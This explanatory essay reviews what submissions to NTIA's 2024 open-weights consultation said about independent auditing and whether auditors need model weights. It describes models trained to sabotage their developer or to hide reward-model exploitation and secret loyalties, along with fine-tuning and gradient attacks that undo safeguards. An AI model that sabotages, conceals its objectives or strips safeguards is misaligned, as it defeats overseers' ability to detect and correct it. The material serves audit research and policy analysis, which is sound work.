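# What submissions to NTIA's 2024 open-weights consultation said about independent auditing

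## The consultation and its questions about auditing

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) advises the US president on telecommunications and information policy. In February 2024 it asked the public about the risks and benefits of powerful artificial intelligence (AI) models whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine its output for a given input. Some developers keep the weights private and let people use the model only through a website or another hosted service. Many respondents argued about whether outsiders need published weights to audit a model's behavior and its developer's claims, or whether a developer could give selected outsiders enough access without publishing the weights.

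### Why NTIA asked, and when

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe, secure and trustworthy development and use of AI, on 30 October 2023. Section 4.6 covers models whose weights are widely available. Biden saw substantial benefits for innovation in these models, but also substantial security risks, such as the removal of a model's built-in safeguards. He instructed the Secretary of Commerce to consult companies, academics, civil society and other interested parties, and to report to him on risks, benefits and policy within 270 days, by late July 2024. NTIA, which is part of the Department of Commerce, took on the task. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 (White House, *House Document 119-28*, 2025), after NTIA had finished the work.

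Alan Davidson, the head of NTIA, opened the consultation on 13 December 2023 at the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil society group in Washington. In *Remarks of Assistant Secretary Alan Davidson on Open Artificial Intelligence Models*, Davidson (2023) put air quotes around "open source" because the phrase means something quite different for AI than for ordinary software. He said that part of the job was to make the conversation more precise. The formal request for comment was published in the Federal Register (2024), the US government's official journal, on 26 February, with comments due by 27 March.

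NTIA published its final report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), in July. It advised the government to monitor the risks of open weights without restricting them for the time being. NTIA counted 332 comments and two public events, which it did not name. They were probably the December meeting and a discussion on 21 March 2024 at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, where Davidson spoke again. The Commerce Secretary also moderated a smaller roundtable on accountability and AI evaluation, among other subjects, according to the Department of Commerce's *Readout of Secretary Raimondo's Meeting with Stakeholders on Open AI Models*. The guests came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, several civil society groups and a Stanford research centre. The Open Source Initiative's *NTIA engages civil society on questions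 of open foundation models for AI* describes another small meeting, a two-hour listening session for non-profit organisations.

### The terms

A foundation model is a general-purpose model that people can adapt to many tasks. The consultation concerned a legal subset, the dual-use foundation model. Under Biden's executive order, such a model has at least tens of billions of parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), is trained on broad data, and is useful in a wide range of contexts. It must also perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety. The order's examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. Adding safeguards does not remove a model from the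 category. NTIA conceded that many capable models with public weights have fewer than 10 billion parameters, which puts them below the size threshold. It also invited comments on models outside the definition, so the submissions cover a wider range of models than the legal category.

An open-weight model is one whose weights the public can download, whether or not the developer also publishes the training data and code. With a closed-weight model, the developer keeps the weights and outsiders can use the model only through a hosted service. People who have a model's weights can run it on their own computers, and can fine-tune it (train it further on new data) for much less than it costs to build a model from scratch. The developer can neither recall the weights nor see how people use them.

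An independent audit is an examination of a model, or of its developer's claims about it, by someone the developer does not control. NTIA's glossary does not define the term, or the two kinds of access that much of the argument depends on. Black-box access lets someone only send inputs to a model and read its outputs, as an ordinary chatbot user does. White-box access lets them inspect, run and modify the weights directly. A few developers offer something in between by letting customers fine-tune a closed model through an application programming interface (API), which one program uses to send requests to another. The weights stay on the developer's machines.

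Under structured access, the developer or a government decides who may do what with a model, and the weights are not public. NTIA gave the example of a developer that shares the weights with vetted researchers but not with the general public. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has white-box access to it, but the example shows that vetted researchers can have white-box access to a closed model too. An argument that auditors need the weights therefore does not by itself show that everyone should have them.

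Marginal risk is the risk that open weights add beyond what closed-weight models and existing technology already pose, and marginal benefit is the equivalent on the other side. NTIA set three conditions for counting an effect as marginal:

1. Its size differs between open-weight and closed-weight dual-use models.
2. It is greater than the effect of other technology, such as search engines, and of AI models outside the legal definition.
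3. It arises from future releases, over and above the models whose weights are already public.

The third condition arises because nobody can withdraw weights after publication. NTIA thought it most relevant to policies that would restrict release.

This standard is demanding when applied to auditing. If a university laboratory examines published weights and finds a hidden flaw, the discovery is a marginal benefit of publication only if the laboratory could not have made it through the developer's hosted service or as a vetted guest with structured access. Some commenters praised open weights for the audits they permit, while others thought controlled access would do as well. They were in effect disagreeing about how often such discoveries require published weights. NTIA reported general agreement that it should look at marginal effects, and quoted seventeen comments supporting this, including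 ones from Meta, Microsoft, the consumer group Public Knowledge and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security.

### Openness as a matter of degree

A model can be partly open, because its developer can release or withhold the weights, code, training data and documentation separately and attach conditions to each. For example, Meta released the weights and model code for its Llama models with a licence and a model card, which summarises a model's technical details and intended uses, but did not fully describe the training data.

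Commenters who otherwise disagreed said that openness is a matter of degree, and NTIA quoted eight of them. The Open Technology Institute (2024), a civil society group that belongs to the think tank New America, denied that there was any "easy binary" between open and closed models. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, placed systems claimed to be open on a spectrum of access, with different benefits and risks at each point. Google and Intel made similar points, as did SIIA, the main trade association of the information business. SIIA's *Response to NTIA's Request for Comment Regarding Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence* (2024) treats weights as one of several components that a developer can share to varying degrees.

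This agreement is real but carries limited weight, because the commenters were endorsing a premise that NTIA had offered them. The agency's request described "gradients" of openness and cited earlier work on the idea, and Davidson (2024) welcomed the same view in *National Security and Open Weight Models* six days before comments closed. Agreeing that openness comes in degrees also does not settle what degree an auditor needs.

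### The questions that bear on auditing

The request contained 52 questions in nine numbered groups. No group was specifically about auditing, and the four questions that address it most directly are in three different groups.

Question 5f, in the group on safety and technical issues, deals most directly with auditing. NTIA asked which components of a foundation model need to be available, "and to whom", for people to analyse, evaluate, certify or red-team it. (To red-team a model is to attack it deliberately to find its faults.) A commenter could therefore say that the weights need to be available, but only to a few vetted laboratories. NTIA also asked for particular evaluations and the component each requires, which surely varies. A test of how a chatbot replies to medical questions may need only those replies, while a study of the calculations inside the model needs the weights.

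In question 5g, NTIA asked whether there are means to test or verify weights, and what methodologies exist to audit weights or foundation models. It defined neither "verify" nor "audit" in the request. A commenter could take verification to mean confirming that a file contains the model its developer described, or confirming that the model is safe.

In question 3b, NTIA asked how wide availability of weights can improve the safety, security and trustworthiness of AI, and the public's preparedness for its risks. The wording implies that some improvement is possible, as one would expect in a group of questions about benefits, but none of the questions about risks singled out a loss of oversight. The closest counterpart is question 7b, which asked whether open weights might "facilitate, or else frustrate" government regulation of AI.

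Advocates of structured access could make their case under question 1d(i). In 1d, NTIA asked whether some forms of access bring more benefit or more risk than others, and in 1d(i) it asked whether any promising future form could strike a better balance. Question 1d refers to access to an *open* foundation model, and its examples include web applications and APIs as well as running a model on one's own hardware. It had to be read broadly to cover proposals that developers keep their weights and give auditors access by other means. NTIA also asked about components other than weights (question 4), evaluations that could help to decide on a release (5a), and whether particular people or entities should or should not have access (7j).

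In the background section of its request, NTIA wrote that open models can allow "greater oversight by technical experts, researchers, academics", and people from the security community. It also listed "failures of effective oversight" and a lack of clear accountability among the ways in which open models could cause harm. The two statements are compatible because they concern oversight of different things. Researchers who have the weights can scrutinise the model more closely, but a developer that has given the weights away can no longer monitor users or cut off one who misuses the model. Much of the argument in the comments is easier to follow with this distinction in mind, because a commenter can be right about one kind of oversight without having shown anything about the other.

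### What the comments can show

The most detailed study of who replied is *Talking to a Brick Wall* (2025), by Susan Ariel Aaronson, a political scientist at George Washington University. After removing duplicates, Aaronson counted 326 comments. Individuals sent 241 of them, about three quarters, and 81 of these individuals gave no name. The rest came from 30 firms; 25 think tanks, university groups and research institutes; 17 non-profit organisations; 9 trade associations; and 4 others. Most commenters answered only one or two questions, and a few sent tweets or artwork. The cloud company Databricks was among the very few that answered every question.

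These people chose to write, and most of those who identified themselves had a direct stake in the outcome, so counting how many took each position would be misleading. Most of the commenters, especially individuals, favoured open-source AI. Yet Aaronson also cites a 2023 YouGov online poll of 1,128 people in which 23 per cent supported open-sourcing powerful models, 47 per cent opposed it and 30 per cent did not know. The question mentioned biological weapons among the opponents' arguments, which may have led some people to oppose it, but the gap between the poll and the comments is still too wide to treat the comments as a sample of public opinion. The consultation asked 52 questions and allowed thirty days for replies, so a commenter who did not address auditing may simply have had other priorities.

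A commenter's claim that auditors can do serious work only with the weights, or that an API is sufficient, is only as good as the reasons and outside evidence behind it, because the comments did not test such claims. They are a public record of what each party was willing to argue, which readers can compare with what that party stood to gain. OpenAI, which sells access to closed models, wrote that keeping the weights had let it continue studying and reducing risks after release. Databricks, whose customers build on open models, expected openness to advance research and competition. These interests do not make either statement false, but they are a reason to look for support elsewhere.

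Aaronson is harsher on NTIA than on the commenters. She says the agency barely referred to the comments in its final report and did little to seek out a broad range of views. Part of this criticism goes too far. NTIA's endnotes quote dozens of submissions, some at length, and the Secretary's roundtable was the kind of outreach she found no evidence of. She is right that NTIA published no summary of the comments. NTIA's staff chose what to include in the endnotes to support particular sentences, so a reader who relies on them sees only that selection.

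Academics, civil society organisations, companies, and groups that work on the safety of advanced AI made most of the arguments. Commenters within each of these categories disagreed with one another, and some fit two categories.

Companies' positions roughly matched what they sell. Databricks wanted to allow open weights even for the most advanced models, and GitHub, which hosts software and models, saw no evidence that would justify restrictions. OpenAI said it had worked with Microsoft to stop state-linked hackers from using its models, and that this would have been impossible if the weights had been public.

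Civil society groups were also divided. CDT and the Open Technology Institute urged NTIA to judge open models by their marginal risk. Access Now, a digital rights group, warned that malicious users could remove safety features. Thorn, a child-protection organisation, wrote that offenders were already using openly shared models to make sexual abuse material.

Among academics, Rishi Bommasani and his co-authors stressed both tremendous benefits and risks, and asked for a comparison with closed models and search engines. The Johns Hopkins centre accepted that comparison but warned that less than a month after the release of Evo, a biological model with public weights, someone had fine-tuned it on data about a class of viruses that infect humans.

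The safety groups had more in common, but they differed over the remedy. One of the two main recommendations in the Center for AI Policy's *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024) was to prevent the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available. The Transformative Futures Institute emphasized structured access as an alternative to releasing the weights. Developers could give a wide range of users access through APIs, for example, while continually evaluating safety and keeping the ability to block misuse.

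## What auditors can learn with and without the weights

Commenters who valued open weights for auditing often did not distinguish the claim that a useful audit needs the weights from the claim that the weights are enough for one. The two claims require different evidence. An auditor may find serious faults through a hosted service, and may be unable to explain what went wrong even with the model's weights.

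### The case for needing the weights

In a passage that NTIA quoted, IBM wrote that without "deep access", which includes the weights, evaluations will be "severely limited in their effectiveness". RAND, a policy research institute, argued that the more people examine a model, the more likely someone is to notice weaknesses and biases that the developer overlooked, as happens with open-source software. RAND also thought that structured access could provide many of the same benefits. The government's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which replied in May 2024, expected responsibly developed open models to be, on the whole, less prone to harm and misuse than models that the public cannot audit.

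CDT (2024) also compared open weights with open-source software, but listed the comparison's weak points. A programmer can spot a mistake by reading source code, whereas nobody can read billions of weights. The faults that worry people in models are mostly harmful outputs, not security flaws in the code. A corrected version does not replace the copies people have already downloaded, and malicious users may prefer those copies. Publishing weights therefore lets more people run tests, and the benefit depends on how good those tests are.

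CDT also made the most detailed argument for white-box audits, drawing on a January 2024 paper by Casper, Ezell and colleagues, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. With black-box access, an auditor can run standard test questions or search for inputs that cause problems. CDT objected that this works only if a reliable test exists or the auditor happens to find such an input. Small changes in wording can greatly change the results, which makes them hard to reproduce. Some large models also combine several specialised parts, and an auditor who cannot see the parts may test one and miss the rest.

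CDT's main example was a study of dialect by Valentin Hofmann and colleagues, from the same month as the comments. The study found that OpenAI's closed model GPT-4 was more likely to suggest a death sentence for a defendant whose statement was in African American English than for one whose statement was in standard American English. But the researchers could not run all their tests on GPT-4. One test compared the probabilities that a model gives to many different adjectives, and OpenAI's API gave probabilities for only the five most likely next tokens (words or parts of words). Another required perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts a text, which they also could not calculate through the API. CDT saw this as an inherent limitation of testing closed models, but that goes too far, because OpenAI could have supplied the missing probabilities while keeping the weights private. The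 researchers also obtained their most alarming result, the one about death sentences, without the weights.

Several other examples in the comments also prove less than their authors wanted:

- CDT wrote that researchers could not have found child sexual abuse material in LAION, a collection of images used to train many models, if it had been closed. That is an argument for open data.
- CDT credited open models with making possible the basic research on how easily fine-tuning undoes a model's safeguards. A few pages later it reported that the same study had found the same weakness in GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, through OpenAI's fine-tuning API.
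- EleutherAI, a non-profit laboratory that publishes its models, pointed to a study of memorization by Google researchers and others, who had written that they could not have done it without EleutherAI's models and its training data. The data mattered at least as much as the weights. To find out whether a model repeats passages from its training data, a researcher has to know what was in the data, and can then run the test by giving the model the start of a passage and reading what follows.
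- Google cited a method for reducing gender bias in BERT, a language model that it had released in 2018. This did require access to the model's internal numbers, but BERT is far smaller than the models the consultation was about.

Rishi Bommasani and 20 co-authors, in a response published by Stanford HAI (2024), a university institute for AI research, made the narrower, more defensible claim that weights are essential for several forms of research on interpretability (how a model works inside), security and safety. They also said that weights let outside auditors and journalists look more deeply, and that broader scrutiny reveals problems that developers miss. The study they cited for this last point, by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini, concerned audits of commercial AI products, so it supports outside scrutiny in general more than publishing weights.

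### What an auditor can do with the weights

Two teams that download the same weights can confirm that their copies match, use identical settings and repeat a test years later, because the file doesn't change. A developer can change a hosted model at any time, so a second team that repeats a test may be testing a different model. Companies that build on closed models told CDT that frequent changes cause them trouble. A developer could provide much of the same benefit by keeping an old version running for auditors, but the auditors would have to trust that it was the old version.

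The weights also let an auditor examine a model's internal calculations. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer calculates long lists of numbers, called activations, that feed into the next. Suppose an auditor suspects that a recruiting model treats applicants differently according to their dialect. The auditor gives it pairs of statements that differ only in dialect, records the activations, and trains a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the dialect from the activations. If the probe succeeds on new pairs, the activations contain information about dialect, even if the model's replies look even-handed. To test whether that information affects the replies, the auditor can alter the activations to remove it and see whether the recommendations change.

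Access to the weights also makes searching for failures more efficient. An auditor with only black-box access has to change an input and see what happens, whereas one with the weights can calculate a gradient. The gradient shows how a small change to each part of the input would affect a chosen quantity, such as the probability that the model begins to answer a forbidden request. This works well for images because a pixel can be made very slightly brighter. Text consists of separate tokens that can't be changed slightly, so the auditor uses the gradient to shortlist replacement tokens, tries them, keeps the best one and repeats. CDT conceded that such methods have worked less well on language than on images.

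Attacks found in this way sometimes work on closed models as well. Researchers have used Vicuna, a chatbot based on Meta's Llama, to look for attacks to try on GPT-4, and NTIA noted that one method of bypassing Llama 2's safeguards also worked on GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. Open weights can therefore help people audit other models, though they help attackers in the same way.

Finally, an auditor can fine-tune the model to find out whether its developer has removed an ability or only hidden it. A model that refuses to explain how to make a poison may lack the knowledge, or may have learned to refuse. The auditor trains it on a few examples of answering such requests, then asks about poisons that were not in the examples. If it answers correctly, it probably already had the knowledge. To check that the training did not teach the answers, the auditor can give the same training to a model that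 never had the knowledge.

A small amount of fine-tuning can undo a model's safeguards. In the study of safeguards that CDT cited, fewer than 100 harmful examples largely undid them. In another study, 340 examples undid GPT-4's with a success rate of 95 per cent. The experiments on OpenAI's models showed that auditors can sometimes run this test through an API. But a company that offers fine-tuning can screen the training examples, and an auditor's examples look just like an attacker's, so screening may block the audit too. An auditor with the weights can run the test without the company's cooperation.

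### A worked example: 1,000 queries without a failure

Suppose an auditor draws 1,000 queries at random from those that people send to a model, and the model handles every one correctly. If its true failure rate is *p*, the probability of this result is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰. That probability falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 0.003, so the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3 per cent. The true rate may be much lower, but the test has not ruled out a rate that would produce about 3,000 failures in a million similar uses. The bound is roughly three divided by the number of queries, so lowering it to one failure in a million would take about three million queries without a failure.

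The calculation assumes that later uses resemble the sample. If a certain phrase always makes the model fail but occurs in only one query in a billion, a random sample of 1,000 has about one chance in a million of including it, yet anyone who knows the phrase can cause a failure every time. Failures can also depend on where the model is used. Anthropic trained three versions of an internal model to sabotage the company, for example by deleting data or making damaging changes to code. The models did this in work inside Anthropic but generally not elsewhere. An auditor who sampled only ordinary customers' queries would learn almost nothing about the sabotage, however large the sample.

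White-box tests search for such cases directly. The auditor can follow gradients towards inputs that produce a failure, compare the activations in different settings, or fine-tune the model and see what behaviour emerges. But if a gradient search finds no dangerous phrase, the auditor cannot derive a bound like the 0.3 per cent, because nobody knows what share of dangerous phrases the search would have found. Having the weights does not tighten the original bound either, since the same 1,000 queries give the same answer on a downloaded copy, although the auditor can run as many more as the hardware allows. An auditor needs both kinds of test to learn how often a model fails in ordinary use and how badly it can fail under attack.

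### Experiments since the consultation

Nine months after Casper and colleagues, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) started instead from the position that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit, because it provides concrete evidence about the system and how it would behave in practice. Black-box access works whatever the model's internal design and carries fewer risks than stronger access. The paper left open when an auditor needs more. This is a better question than whether black-box access is sufficient in general, and researchers have since begun to test it experimentally.

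In 2025, researchers at Anthropic ran what they called an auditing game. They trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams who did not know this then investigated the model. The three teams with access to the weights and training data discovered the hidden objective, but the fourth, which had only black-box access, did not.

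This is weaker support for IBM and CDT than it looks, because it comes from one model and four teams. If access made no difference and one team was going to fail anyway, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team without the weights. The successful teams also had the training data as well as the weights, and studied it alongside the model's behaviour and internal activity, so their success does not show what the weights alone would have achieved. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, published a copy of such a model with its data, so that others can try their own methods on it.

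A larger experiment had different results. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained hidden behaviours into 56 language models. Some deferred too readily to users, some opposed AI regulation and some had secret loyalties, and none admitted it when asked. An AI agent then investigated the models with different sets of tools. Tools for looking inside the models sometimes helped, but the agent did best with black-box tools. Its success also depended heavily on the training method. It did better when the behaviour had been trained in with synthetic documents than with demonstrations, and further training to resist discovery made the task harder still.

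AuditBench measures how well one agent can use particular tools, not how much the weights could reveal. A skilled person might get more out of the internal tools than the agent did, and behaviours that researchers plant on purpose may differ from those that arise by accident. The black-box result also depends on white-box work, because the researchers could fill the benchmark with known faults only by training the models themselves. Even so, the result is evidence against the claim that black-box audits are bound to be shallow. The evidence up to 2026 supports the modest version of the commenters' first claim, that some tests require the weights but a useful audit often does not. It is less clear that those tests already find more than well-designed questioning does.

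### What the weights leave out

Even supporters of openness rarely claimed that weights alone are enough. Hugging Face (2024), which hosts a large share of the world's open models, wrote that "maximally open systems" help to identify flaws and biases, and it included training data and evaluation methods among the things to open. It warned that poor documentation makes this less effective. The AI Policy and Governance Working Group (2024), whose submission the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton published, thought that wide access would bring the most benefit if developers also shared training data and avoided restrictive licences. Bommasani and his co-authors also mentioned checkpoints, the copies of a model that its developer saves at different stages of training. Researchers need both checkpoints and training data for some work on how biases arise.

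An auditor might find that a model gives worse medical advice about women than about men. The weights may show where in the model the difference arises, but not whether the developer used too few texts about women, used biased texts, or introduced the problem later, when people rated the model's answers. Without the training data and earlier versions of the model, the auditor can report the fault but only guess at its cause, and a fix for the wrong cause may not last.

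Many people who are free to download a large open model lack the hardware to examine it. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, pointed out that people may lack the computing power to experiment with open models rigorously and at scale. The Alliance for Trust in AI, an industry group, saw significant barriers to running and modifying large models. Both were writing mainly about who can develop AI, but the same limits apply to auditors. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, more than a single Nvidia H100, a leading AI chip at the time, could hold. When Elon Musk's company xAI released its much larger model Grok in March 2024, a TechCrunch journalist advised readers without about a dozen H100s not to bother downloading it.

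CSET also observed that the documentation of open models varies widely in detail. It was franker than most commenters about how little anyone knew, and wanted more research into how different degrees of access affect outsiders' ability to evaluate a model. MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, said open models were central to creating widely trusted tests. But it saw limits in relying only on open or only on closed models, and urged researchers to use both. A test developed only on open models may fail on the leading closed ones, and researchers who study only closed models cannot look inside them to check what the test measures.

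### Auditing a product in use

A model also differs from the product that people use. A company that builds a chatbot on an open model usually adds written instructions, filters on inputs and outputs, and its own documents or customer records, and it may also fine-tune the model. An auditor who downloads the original weights will see none of this. The product may be safer than the model because a filter catches harmful replies, or more harmful because of an instruction the company wrote.

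Civil rights groups were mostly concerned with products of this kind. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2024) submitted its comment with the Center for American Progress and the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights. The three groups wanted independent third parties to audit a system before it goes into use and regularly afterwards, in conditions close to actual use. They wanted auditors to consult the communities affected and consider how well trained the system's operators are likely to be. They noted that third-party auditors often have no direct access to the model or its training data, and said that openness, which they took to include data and source code, "may" help.

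In their examples, being able to test the product in use and see what happened to the people it dealt with matters more than having a copy of the underlying model. One example was a property company's chatbot that systematically turned away people who pay their rent with housing vouchers. Testers can detect this by sending the chatbot enquiries that differ only in whether they mention a voucher. To find the cause, they would want the company's instructions to the chatbot and its records of who received a viewing. Another example was a Bloomberg investigation that found racial bias in OpenAI's GPT when used for recruitment, although OpenAI had not published the weights.

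## Whether auditors can get access without public release

An auditor who needs a model's weights does not need everyone else to have them too. Several commenters used this point to argue for structured access over publication. The full argument depends on three claims:

1. A developer can give selected auditors deep enough access to a closed model.
2. Audits by selected people bring most of the benefit that audits by anyone would bring.
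3. Publishing the weights creates risks that nobody can undo.

If all three are true of a model, auditing is not a good reason to publish its weights, although competition or privacy might be. Most commenters defended only one or two of them.

### Who argued for selected access

Anthony Barrett, who works on AI risk management at the University of California, Berkeley, argued most directly that auditors can get access without public release. In a passage that NTIA quoted, he wrote that the benefits of independent evaluation "are not necessarily best supported by making model weights widely available". He thought developers could also achieve them by giving independent researchers safe and protected access. He wanted developers to begin with structured access and publish the weights only if no substantial harm emerged over a sufficient period. OpenAI (2024) described doing something similar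 with GPT-2 in 2019, when it released a family of models gradually, saw no significant misuse and then published the full weights. Staged release gives auditors time to work, but a lack of harm while a model is behind an API is weak evidence about what will happen after publication, when users can remove the safeguards.

RAND's comment supports both sides. Its praise for the wide scrutiny that open weights allow favors publication, while its view that structured access keeps many of the benefits favors restricted release. The two views are consistent, because RAND did not say that structured access keeps all the benefits. RAND described an API as the most common form of structured access. An ordinary API lets many people test a model but not look inside it, whereas sharing the weights with a few laboratories allows deep tests by very few people. Neither allows the same wide scrutiny as open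 weights.

The Transformative Futures Institute and OpenAI defended controlled access mainly as a way for developers to monitor users. NTIA pointed out that the state-linked hackers OpenAI had caught were using closed models, so keeping the weights private had not deterred them. OpenAI's success in catching hackers also does not show that outsiders can audit OpenAI. Its comment does not discuss independent audits, though it lists academic research on models' internals among the benefits of open weights.

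In its *NTIA AI Open Model Weights RFC* (2024), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on preventing catastrophes from AI that is smarter than people, conceded that open access lets many more outside researchers study models and work on reducing their risks. It considered this an important reason to make current models more open. For more capable future models, it wanted the government to fund and promote limited access to their internals, perhaps through the National AI Research Resource, a federal programme that gives researchers computing power and data. It also wanted regulators to be able to audit developers. MIRI therefore treated adequate limited access as something that still had to be built.

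Other groups that worried about open weights said less about audits. The Center for AI Policy mainly recommended keeping high-risk weights private and improving forecasts of when highly capable AI might arrive, neither of which concerns audits. In *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, Caleb Withers (2024) of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, listed scrutiny among the benefits of open weights but doubted how much outsiders would gain. He wrote that the internal workings of these models are very hard to interpret and that isolating a particular bug or backdoor is impractical. He also noted that white-box access seems to help people find especially strong attacks, and asked for more evidence of this kind. If he is right about the difficulty, seeing the weights is less useful to selected auditors as well as to the public, so the public loses less when developers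 keep them private.

### The forms that access can take

Arrangements for testing a closed model differ greatly in what they let an auditor do.

| Arrangement | What the auditor can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary API | Send inputs and read outputs | The developer can change the model or suspend the account |
| Research API | Also see full probabilities, test old versions and versions without safeguards, and fine-tune | The developer decides which functions to offer, and may see the tests |
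| Remote access to internals | Also record and alter activations and calculate gradients, on the developer's machines | The auditor has to trust that this is the model customers use |
| On-site inspection | Also read training records and question staff | It is slow and expensive, so few auditors can do it |
| Weights shared with vetted auditors | Run any test that a member of the public could run on published weights | Copies can leak |

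A research API could have supplied the probabilities missing from the dialect study. MIRI's comment links to a 2023 study by Benjamin Bucknall and Robert Trager that examines what access outside researchers need and how developers could provide it. On-site inspection can reveal more than public release does if the inspector also sees the training data and earlier versions of the model that help explain a fault.

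Weights shared only with vetted people have leaked before. In February 2023 Meta offered its first Llama model to researchers who applied for it, and within about a week someone had posted the weights online. In early 2024 the French company Mistral said that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked a model. MIRI cited both cases as evidence that weights tend to spread, and said they are safer when stored in fewer places. Independence and security therefore conflict, because each additional auditor with a copy is another possible source of a leak. Remote access largely avoids this problem, but the auditor must then work on the developer's machines.

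Structured access also costs money. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted that academic laboratories develop most AI tools for designing biological molecules, and that many academics lack the time, funding and infrastructure to run an API. Unlike OpenAI, which can afford to run and staff a research API, a university group may have to choose between publishing its weights and letting hardly anyone test the model.

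### What publication adds to the risk

Barrett's first argument for caution was that users can easily remove an open model's safeguards. Researchers did this to a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200, without making the model noticeably less capable. Developers cannot recall published weights, and some releases do not depend on a hosting site that could take them down. Mistral released its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system designed so that no single party controls it.

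MIRI described two lines of research that might limit the damage. Developers could build models that run only on particular hardware, or models that are hard to fine-tune for specified harmful tasks. The second approach would also obstruct auditors who use fine-tuning to look for hidden abilities.

Releasing a model's weights can also make an audit go out of date. MIRI thought auditors could not yet study a model's internals and establish that it is unable to, for example, find security flaws in software. Even if they could, MIRI thought, anyone with the weights could probably fine-tune the model to add the missing ability, and the finding would then apply only to the original file. A developer can change a closed model too, but it knows when it has done so and can call the auditors back.

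A release can be irreversible without doing much harm. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include companies and civil society groups, asked policymakers to focus on the marginal risks of open release. For a leading model, the marginal risk depends largely on how soon someone else will publish similarly capable weights. The Center for AI Policy put the gap between closed and open models at about a year and a half, and MIRI put it at roughly two years. Unlearn.AI, a company that uses AI in clinical trials, estimated six months to a year. Withers expected the gap to widen as training became more expensive and developers became more secretive. On these 2024 estimates, a developer that withheld its weights would delay the spread of similar abilities but not prevent it. A delay is still useful if people prepare in the meantime. OpenAI suggested, for example, giving operators of critical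 infrastructure early access to new models so they could strengthen their defences.

### Why auditors may distrust a developer's terms

A company that controls access can choose an auditor it expects to be lenient, rule out certain tests, withdraw access after an unwelcome finding, or insist on approving the report. If it can see the auditor's questions, it can also train the model to do well on them. An auditor with a downloaded copy faces none of these obstacles. CSET made a related point about the whole industry, writing that downloadable weights may reduce the concentration of power because the original developers do not control access.

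Two days before comments closed, CDT and the software organisation Mozilla sent the Commerce Secretary a letter, *Openness and Transparency in AI Provide Significant Benefits for Society* (2024). Nearly 50 academics and civil society organisations signed it (Mozilla, 2024). They asked the White House and Congress to be very cautious about regulating the publication of open models, according to the Open Source Initiative's *Letter to U.S. Commerce Secretary Raimondo urging protection of openness and transparency*. One reason they gave was that open models support reproducible research. Reproducibility matters for audits because if only one approved laboratory may examine a model, nobody else can check that laboratory's results.

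In its comment, Mozilla argued that openness makes AI safer and more accountable by enabling more research and supporting independent scrutiny. It also warned that concentrating research in fewer and fewer laboratories could entrench existing approaches. Auditing could have the same problem, since a few approved auditors who trained together and use similar methods may well overlook the same faults. EleutherAI wanted open weights partly so that a wider range of people could audit models for safety. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, thought that widely available weights might foster more independent evaluation, according to the Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA’s AI Open Model Weights RFC*. Better contracts between developers and auditors would not address these commenters' concerns about how many people can examine a model and how varied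 those people are.

Even people who test a closed model through its ordinary public service may need protection from the developer. Shayne Longpre and colleagues made this case in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), which appeared during the consultation. Companies' terms of service typically forbid the behaviour that a safety researcher has to try, such as getting round safeguards, and a company can suspend the researcher's account or threaten legal action. The image-generation company Midjourney, for example, suspended the accounts of Reid Southen, an artist who was testing whether its model reproduced copyrighted film images. Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies make two promises:

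- A legal safe harbor, under which the company would not take legal action over good-faith safety research that followed its rules for disclosing faults.
- A technical safe harbor, under which it would not suspend researchers' accounts for such work. To keep the company from deciding alone who counts as a researcher, universities or other trusted bodies could vet applicants, or the company could offer a transparent appeal.

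Hugging Face cited the safe harbor proposal in its comment. A safe harbor would make testers much less afraid to do black-box testing, and it would help people whom no developer would have chosen as auditors. It would not help with tests that require the weights, because it doesn't give anyone access to them.

### Taking the decision away from the developer

The developer need not decide who gets access. A law could require it to admit qualified auditors chosen by a regulator and forbid it to block their findings. Alternatively, a public body could hold a copy of the weights and run auditors' tests on its own machines. This would hide the test questions from the developer and prevent auditors from taking the weights away.

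Evidence from pollution auditing suggests that such arrangements can make a large difference. Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Esther Duflo and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in which some plants were instead assigned auditors at random. A central fund paid these auditors, and other inspectors rechecked some of their readings. Under the old system, auditors had reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, when the true figure was 59 per cent. The randomly assigned auditors reported much more truthfully, and the plants they audited cut their pollution.

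Auditors of AI models have no measurement to recheck that is as simple as a particulate reading. NTIA observed that evaluations differ and that it is hard to specify the ways a model can fail. A regulator could still copy the method of choosing and paying auditors, because that method does not depend on what they measure.

On 27 March 2024, the day comments closed, NTIA published a separate report calling for the government to require independent audits of high-risk AI systems that directly affect rights and safety, according to Axios' *NTIA calls for high-risk AI audits* (2024). Such a requirement would address the complaint that developers can refuse or dismiss auditors. It would do less to address EleutherAI's complaint, because a regulator that worries about leaks will also keep the number of auditors small.

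### Access to closed models since 2025

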